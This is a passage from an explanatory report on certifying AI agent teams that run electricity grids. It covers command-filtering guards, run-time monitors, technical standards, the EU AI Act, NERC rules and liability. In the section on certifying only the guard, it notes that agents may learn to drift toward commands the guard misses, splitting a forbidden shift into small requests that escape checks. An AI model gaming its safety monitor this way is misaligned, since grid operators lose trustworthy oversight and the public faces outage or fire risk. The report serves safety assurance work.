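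On a 14-substation grid with forced line outages, the unguarded agent survived for an average of 50 of 200 steps and the guarded one for 158. The highest line loading with the guard still averaged 114 per cent of the limit. An outage can overload a line before any agent acts, and doing nothing doesn't relieve it. Another guarded agent, which chose from higher-level switching plans, survived all 200 steps with an average peak of 85 per cent. On a larger grid, all the agents survived with or without a guard, so that test provides little evidence of the guard's value. Malik ran only 20 stress tests per version and left teams of agents for later work.

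The windy district has the same problem. The south line carries 300 MW against a rating of 250, and it can stand this for twenty minutes. Suppose the agents send their commands to the guard one at a time, and it uses one of three rules:

| Command | South line afterwards | Block if any line would be over its rating | Also allow commands that reduce an existing overload | Same, with an N-1 check of the neighbour's area |
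|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery absorbs 12 MW | 288 MW | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Wind farm cuts 8 MW | 292 MW | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Switching moves 30 MW | 270 MW | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Switching moves 50 MW | 250 MW | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

The strictest-sounding rule blocks all three useful commands and allows the one command that the neighbour's agent had good reason to reject. Only the last rule handles every case correctly, and applying it requires a current model of another company's transformers.

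Guards that each check only one company's commands can also repeat the agents' original mistake. If two such guards each approve a 30 MW shift onto the shared line at the same moment, the line again carries 120 MW. Either one guard has to check all the commands in sequence, or the guards have to reserve capacity from each other. If they reserve capacity from each other, someone has to certify the guards as a group.

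Another difficulty is deciding what to do when every available action is unsafe. The theory behind guards doesn't address this case. Brorholt and colleagues' guarantee applies only while some safe course of action exists, and lightning can leave a grid without one. The N-1 rule is in effect a way to prevent this, because it keeps a remedy ready for every listed loss, but after an unlisted loss there may be no safe action.

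A guard also has to deal with agents that send no command. For the south line, engineers could have the guard cut the wind farm's output by up to 50 MW if the overload remains after fifteen minutes, with the hydroelectric plant making up the difference. If the wind farm doesn't respond, the guard might have to either let the line overheat or disconnect it and lose up to 300 MW at once. Engineers can program either choice, but people have to decide in advance which harm is worse. As engineers add rules like these, the guard changes from a simple filter into something more like another controller.

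### Who certifies the guard's model of the grid?

A guard that simulates commands needs the position of every switch, the flow on every line and the correct ratings. These come from SCADA, the control room's main software and several databases. If a rating is wrong, even a correctly programmed guard can approve a dangerous plan. With the outdated rating of 400 MW, it would have let ten agents load a damaged line with 360 MW. Certifying the guard therefore also means certifying the path that each piece of data takes to reach it.

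Engineers can reduce this dependence. The guard could have its own meters on critical lines and reject any rating older than a set limit. It could also compare the predicted effect of each command with the measured effect, and stop accepting commands if the two disagree. But it will always need a model to predict what will happen if another line fails, because it cannot measure that in advance.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and aviation. The evidence they expect for autonomous robots includes tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, and proof that operators can intervene. A guard that reads the same database as the agents would have trouble passing the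 independence tests.

### Checking the assumptions while the team runs

Every method so far depends on assumptions that may stop being true after the team goes into service. Run-time monitors check whether those assumptions still hold. In the district, a monitor could check that measurements are less than ten seconds old and that the battery delivers the promised power. If either check fails, the agents could fall back to smaller fixed limits that are safe without communication.

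The 2026 workshop report describes an example from space engineering, in which a robotic arm grasps a piece of debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, checked parts of the design beforehand and monitored the rest during operation. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. In physical trials, some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits. The detected faults are good evidence that monitors can catch known kinds of fault, but weaker evidence that they can catch faults nobody has thought of.

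Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose connecting monitors directly to the assurance case. When a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, software reopens the claims that depend on that assumption. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence only where necessary. For example, if the battery's supplier releases new software, engineers need to retest the claims that the battery can absorb 12 MW for two hours and that the team finishes within ten minutes, but not the line ratings.

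The researchers have carried out only the design stage of this scheme, on the nuclear robot. The run-time and update stages are still proposals. Al-Refai and colleagues found little integration of formal verification with run-time monitoring in any of the four fields they surveyed, including power systems. Lee and colleagues also provide templates for keeping an AI system's assurance case up to date, but their worked example is a program that helps a government evaluate tenders, which doesn't control physical equipment.

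For a team of agents, the hard part is knowing which claims an update affects. Good contracts would make this fairly clear. Without them, a cautious engineer would have to mark nearly every claim as uncertain after every update.

### What the technical standards cover so far

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* says the new edition will clarify how the standard applies to AI, human factors and security.

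The draft sorts software into technology classes. Broadly, engineers can assess class I software with existing safety methods, while class II needs additional ones. Class III software has no adequate methods yet. In the draft from BSI, the British standards body, IEC 61508 applies directly to class I, but applies to class II only together with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

That document is still in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, lists its three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A guard around a team of agents would fall under the second. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists the part with worked examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. Until the series is finished, engineers can use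 the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers the same three subjects but offers guidance instead of requirements.

A certifier can start from these documents when assessing a single AI component. The published description of TS 22440 doesn't mention groups of agents that depend on one another, so a certifier would have to work out how to apply the specification to such groups.

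In aviation, the evidence required to certify software depends on how bad its failure could be. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft has to meet the strictest requirements, while software with no effect on safety has to meet almost none. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents across power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, but it is still only an outline.

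Grading the evidence required for certification by how much harm an agent could do would save a lot of effort on a power grid. An agent that can only reduce a wind farm's output needs much less evidence than one that opens switches on the transmission grid. But the grade has to be based on what the agents can do as a group, since 200 half-megawatt batteries that each look harmless can together produce a 100 MW swing in power.

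### Is it enough to certify the guard?

The best argument for certifying only the guard is that it makes testing feasible. Suppose the agents send a dangerous command once a month, and the company will tolerate one such command reaching the grid every 1,000 years. The guard may then miss at most one in 12,000. By the same rule as before, it would have to block 36,000 dangerous commands in a row. At one second per command, a simulator could run this test in ten hours instead of 3,400 years. The guard would also stay the same when suppliers update their agents, so the company could improve the team without repeating the certification.

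But this calculation assumes a rate at which the agents send dangerous commands. If an update makes them do so every day, the same guard lets one through about every 33 years. The commands used to test the guard must also resemble those the agents actually send. Agents that learn with the guard in place may drift towards commands it fails to block, much as agents can learn to split a forbidden shift into small requests that escape a full check. A miss rate measured before that drift would be much too low.

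A guard also protects only against the hazards its designers included. In Spain, the steps operators took to counter the voltage swings also raised the voltage, and a guard that checked only line loading would have approved them. Some failures involve no dangerous command for a guard to block, such as when agents fail to agree on a plan within the twenty minutes.

Those who want to certify the whole team are therefore right about what can go wrong, but they have no method that works at the size of a real grid. The strongest proofs for teams cover about ten agents in simplified models. If certifiers insisted on a complete proof, companies would give up on agents or, more likely, keep them as "advisers" whose recommendations busy operators approve without checking.

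The most sensible division is to hold the guard to a high safety level and the team to a lower one. The team's assurance case would have to show that all the agents' commands go through the guard, that the agents rarely send dangerous ones, that they act in time, and that someone measures these rates again after every update. It would not have to prove that the agents always choose well. The company would also need a fixed limit on how often the guard may intervene before the agents lose their authority to act.

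How far the guard can ensure safety depends on whether a safe fallback exists. On a railway, the fallback is usually to stop the trains. When a line in the windy district is overloaded, the fallback is to cut the wind farm's output, which costs money but protects the line as long as another plant can replace the power. For a switching action that affects two companies, or a voltage that is already rising, there may be no action that is safe in every case. A company could therefore certify a guarded team of agents to control the wind farm long before it could certify one to operate the switches.

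## What the law and official rules require

A grid company that connects a team of AI agents to its grid has to follow old, detailed grid rules as well as new AI rules. In Europe, the AI rules come mainly from the AI Act of 2024. The Act's main duties for grid systems don't start until 2 December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether companies comply with them. Legal texts are good evidence of what authorities require, but not of whether those requirements make grids safer.

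### Which grid systems are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation fall under a separate route for regulated products, where the Act's requirements apply mostly through each sector's own laws.

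The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the ordinary rules for AI systems cover them. A program is an AI system only if it infers from its input how to produce its output. An agent that learned its policy in a simulator clearly meets this condition, but a coordinator that only applies a fixed formula to update a price may not.

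The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission's page still offers only the draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

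According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft sets three conditions for an AI system used in infrastructure to be high-risk. The system must be a safety component, its use must concern running the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", which governments designate under a separate EU directive. The same switching agent could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company but not at a small distribution company without that designation.

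### What makes something a safety component

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its purpose.

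Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a switching agent sold purely to reduce congestion costs is still a safety component if a wrong command from it could energise a line that a crew is repairing.

In its draft, written before this amendment became law, the Commission interprets the term more narrowly for infrastructure and requires that the system directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. This follows an explanatory recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which adds that such components are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm fits that description well, but a switching agent that the company relies on every day does not. Read literally, the recital could exclude an agent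 from the high-risk class because the infrastructure cannot function without it. That is very unlikely to be the intention, and a recital cannot override the definition, but the final guidelines should settle the point.

### Four agents, one at a time

Suppose the windy district's company buys four agents. Judged separately, they would probably fall into these classes:

| Agent | Job | High-risk? |
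|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Predicts demand and wind output | Probably not |
| Adviser | Warns of overloads and suggests remedies to the operator | Unclear |
| Switching agent | Opens and closes switches to relieve overloads | Very probably |
| Coordinator | Assigns tasks to the switching agent and can stop it | Probably, if the switching agent has a safety function |

The rules are clearest for the forecaster. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, which lists the draft's examples, excludes demand forecasts. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because, although they could mislead companies and so affect the grid's stability, their link to any harm is indirect.

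The closest comparison for the switching agent is in road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that analyses traffic without triggering any changes is not.

The draft's six kinds of safety function include controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. This would cover the coordinator even if it never operates a switch itself. It would also cover a guard that blocks dangerous commands and an AI program that checks whether the guard is working.

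A guard may also change how the law treats the agents it checks. The draft excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. A grid company could similarly argue that its agents endanger nobody as long as an independent guard checks every command. If the guard follows fixed rules, it may not be an AI system, and then the Act's high-risk requirements would apply to neither the agents nor the guard. The argument fails if the guard relies on the same faulty data as the agents.

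### Two examples that disagree

The adviser is harder to classify because the draft treats two similar systems differently. The first, which it lists as high-risk, detects anomalies in data while a grid is running, to monitor critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures and to support decisions about them. The second, which it excludes, also detects anomalies in data while a grid is running, but so that a person can check them. The Commission says the second system only enriches the person's decision and has no direct safety function.

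A third example, also excluded, is a system that warns the control room of an impending outage so that an operator can switch loads in time. The stated reasons are that it is one of several precautions, it does not act on its own, and a false warning causes no outage. However, a missed warning could contribute to an outage, as alarms that failed to sound in Ohio did in 2003.

Timing only partly reconciles the examples. A tool that engineers use to plan later improvements is less critical than one that operators depend on during an emergency, and one excluded example mentions future improvements. The outage warning, however, is for immediate use.

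The excluded examples are also hard to reconcile with the draft's general part, where the European Commission says that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on human involvement. A supplier therefore cannot take a switching agent out of the high-risk class by adding an "approve" button. Human involvement can help only as evidence that the system qualifies for the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects to be of little use for infrastructure. Until the Commission clarifies the examples, a company would be wise to treat an AI system that advises on live overloads as high-risk.

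### Is the unit the agent or the team?

The draft is fairly clear that the Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they form a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

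The forecaster would then lose its exemption. If it predicts that the wind will drop at 14:00 and the switching agent delays a plan as a result, the forecast has shaped the decision. A part stays exempt only if it is separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose, like a program that files the team's reports.

This is the right approach for a team whose failures come from the agents' combined actions, such as two agents each shifting 30 MW onto the same line. But the draft is worded for decisions in individual cases, and its example is an application for public benefits. The approach fits less easily when the agents belong to two grid companies that negotiate across a border. The neighbour's agent helps decide the 30 MW switching plan, but neither company controls the agents on both sides or could document the whole team alone.

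Treating the team as one system also raises the question of who its provider is. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a single supplier delivers the whole team, that supplier is the provider. If a grid company buys four agents and connects them itself, it may well be the provider of the combination. It can also become a provider by changing an agent's purpose, for example by using a forecaster built for electricity traders to steer switching on the grid. Providers decide what their systems are for, but the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses.

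The July amendments help a company in this position. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. If someone else has turned a supplier's product into a high-risk system, the supplier must share documentation and the ways the product is known to fail, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified beforehand that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system, so a grid company should check for such a clause before it buys.

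### Risk, records and human oversight

For a high-risk system, the Act divides the duties between the provider and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. On a grid, the deployer is usually the grid company:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous |
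| Records | Build in automatic logging and write technical documentation | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do this |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, within two days if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure | Inform the provider and the authorities immediately |

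The provider of a grid system also checks its own compliance. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only certain biometric systems may need an outside assessor, so the law does not require one for the windy district's team. Providers can use official European standards to show that they comply. However, standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

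The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 published its final report in 2026, by which time a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them. How much the logs contain may also depend on whether the law treats each agent or the whole team as a system. If the team is one system, its log should show that the neighbour's agent rejected the 50 MW plan. If each agent is a separate system, an investigator may find four complete logs but no record of the negotiation. The Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but not for critical infrastructure. The wind farm's owner would have to rely on a contract to learn why its output fell by 8 MW.

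The Act requires human oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not require human approval for every action, so all four authority levels remain possible. People must be able to halt the system in a safe state, which is harder for a team of grid agents than for a factory machine. If the operator stops the agents while the battery is absorbing 12 MW and the wind farm is holding back 8 MW, and both then return to normal, the south line will be overloaded again. A stop command would have to end the agents' negotiation but keep those commitments in place. The oversight duty also covers people's tendency to trust a machine too much, but an operator who has only three minutes may still miss a mistake.

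*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says it is unclear when an agent's continued learning stops being adaptation that the provider anticipated and becomes a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. It concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. A grid company could avoid most of this difficulty by freezing its agents' policies and releasing any retrained policy as a new numbered version.

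### Systems already in use

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market or in use by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a switching agent in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include state-owned grid companies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are otherwise exempt.

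This gives companies a reason to install agents early and then leave them unchanged. An old agent without proper logs could stay in service indefinitely, while an improved version would have to meet every requirement. But most suppliers update their software often, and a team of agents may quickly lose the exemption when an agent is added or a policy is retrained. The regulation does not define how much change is significant for a team. If one of twenty agents is replaced, the answer could again depend on whether the team legally counts as twenty systems or one.

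### American rules for grids and their operators

The United States regulates grid operation closely, whether or not software is involved. NERC's reliability standards, which were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, are now mandatory, and penalties can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. The standards apply to registered companies, so a company cannot pass its duties on to a supplier or an AI agent.

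Several of these standards would affect how a company could use a team of agents. A company that operates transmission lines must act to keep its area reliable and ensure that the grid's real-time state is assessed at least every 30 minutes. An agent could do the assessment, but the company would still be responsible for it. The company must also train its real-time staff and fill those positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so a program cannot fill the position. Europe's operating rules also require certified control room staff and leave each grid company responsible for its own area.

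Under another standard, when an operator gives a spoken instruction to change something on the grid, the recipient has to repeat it back to prevent misunderstandings. NERC defines such an instruction as a command from operating personnel, which excludes messages between two AI agents. The standard therefore doesn't require an equivalent check that the second agent interpreted "30 MW" as the first one meant it.

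Certified staff do not have to approve every automatic action. NERC has long allowed "remedial action schemes", which detect predetermined conditions and respond by themselves, for example by disconnecting a wind farm when a line trips. The reliability coordinator must review a scheme before a company puts it into service or changes how it works. Planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years and check that it does not interact badly with other schemes and protection systems.

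These rules for remedial action schemes are probably the closest existing model for approving a team of agents that acts on its own, because they cover interactions as well as individual parts. They fit a device armed to disconnect the district's wind farms if the south line fails, but they fit a learning team less well, since it may respond to conditions that nobody predetermined and each retraining could count as a change that needs another review. Reviewers used to schemes that change every few years could not keep up with agents that change every few weeks.

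In 2024, NERC also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It treats the technology as an aid to operators. Because it is a white paper, it creates no duties.

NIST, the US standards institute, is planning more specific guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure, based on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The profile would help companies state what they need from suppliers, and would address requirements such as deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation. Language-model agents may have trouble behaving deterministically, because they can give different answers to the same question. The note's examples include optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert their supervisors, which is close to what the windy district needs.

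The project is at an early stage. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated in April 2026, has a short outline and an invitation to join a group that will comment on the work, but no draft profile. The finished profile would be voluntary unless a regulator or a contract required it, and the grid company would keep all its duties under NERC's standards.

### Who pays when the agents come from several suppliers

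Suppose the team overloads a line, the line sags into a tree, and the fire destroys a family's house. In the EU, the family could make a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The claim would run roughly like this:

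1. The family chooses whom to sue. It can claim against the manufacturer of the whole team, and against the supplier of a defective agent that made the team defective.
2. It presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court can then order the companies to disclose evidence such as logs and test results.
3. It has to prove that the product was defective, that it suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence or the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It can also presume a defect or its causal role if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the claim is likely to be right.
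4. If several companies are liable, the family can collect the full amount from any of them. The companies then divide the cost among themselves.

Once the AI Act's duty to build in logging applies, a court could presume under this directive that an agent without the required logs is defective. Missing records would then weaken the supplier's case instead of the family's.

Proving a defect is hardest when every agent worked as specified. If two agents from different suppliers each moved 30 MW onto the same line after a correct check, each supplier would say that its product was sound. Under the directive, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that will be used with the agent, so an agent that ignores other agents may be defective even if it works perfectly alone. Alternatively, the combination may be the defective product, and its manufacturer is whoever put it together.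 A supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product and not in its own part.

That manufacturer could be the grid company, because the directive includes companies that develop a product for their own use. The company may also be liable for the electricity itself, regardless of its agents. In a 2022 case about the French distributor Enedis, the Court of Justice ruled that a grid company that changes the voltage of electricity before delivering it counts as a producer of that electricity. The court applied the older directive, but electricity is still a product under the new one. If badly coordinated agents raise the voltage and destroy a household's appliances, the household could probably claim directly from the grid company.

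The directive leaves out much of the damage that a blackout causes. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses or property used exclusively for business. A factory that lost a day's production would have to claim under a contract or national law, which often requires proof of fault. Germany also caps what grid companies owe many customers for property damage from supply interruptions, unless the companies were grossly negligent.

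A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier. The Commission proposed it in 2022, with rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Each country's courts therefore still decide questions of fault. In the case of the outdated line rating, a factory owner would have to show that the grid company was careless in managing its database. Where the agents operate across a border, the rules for showing this might differ on each side.
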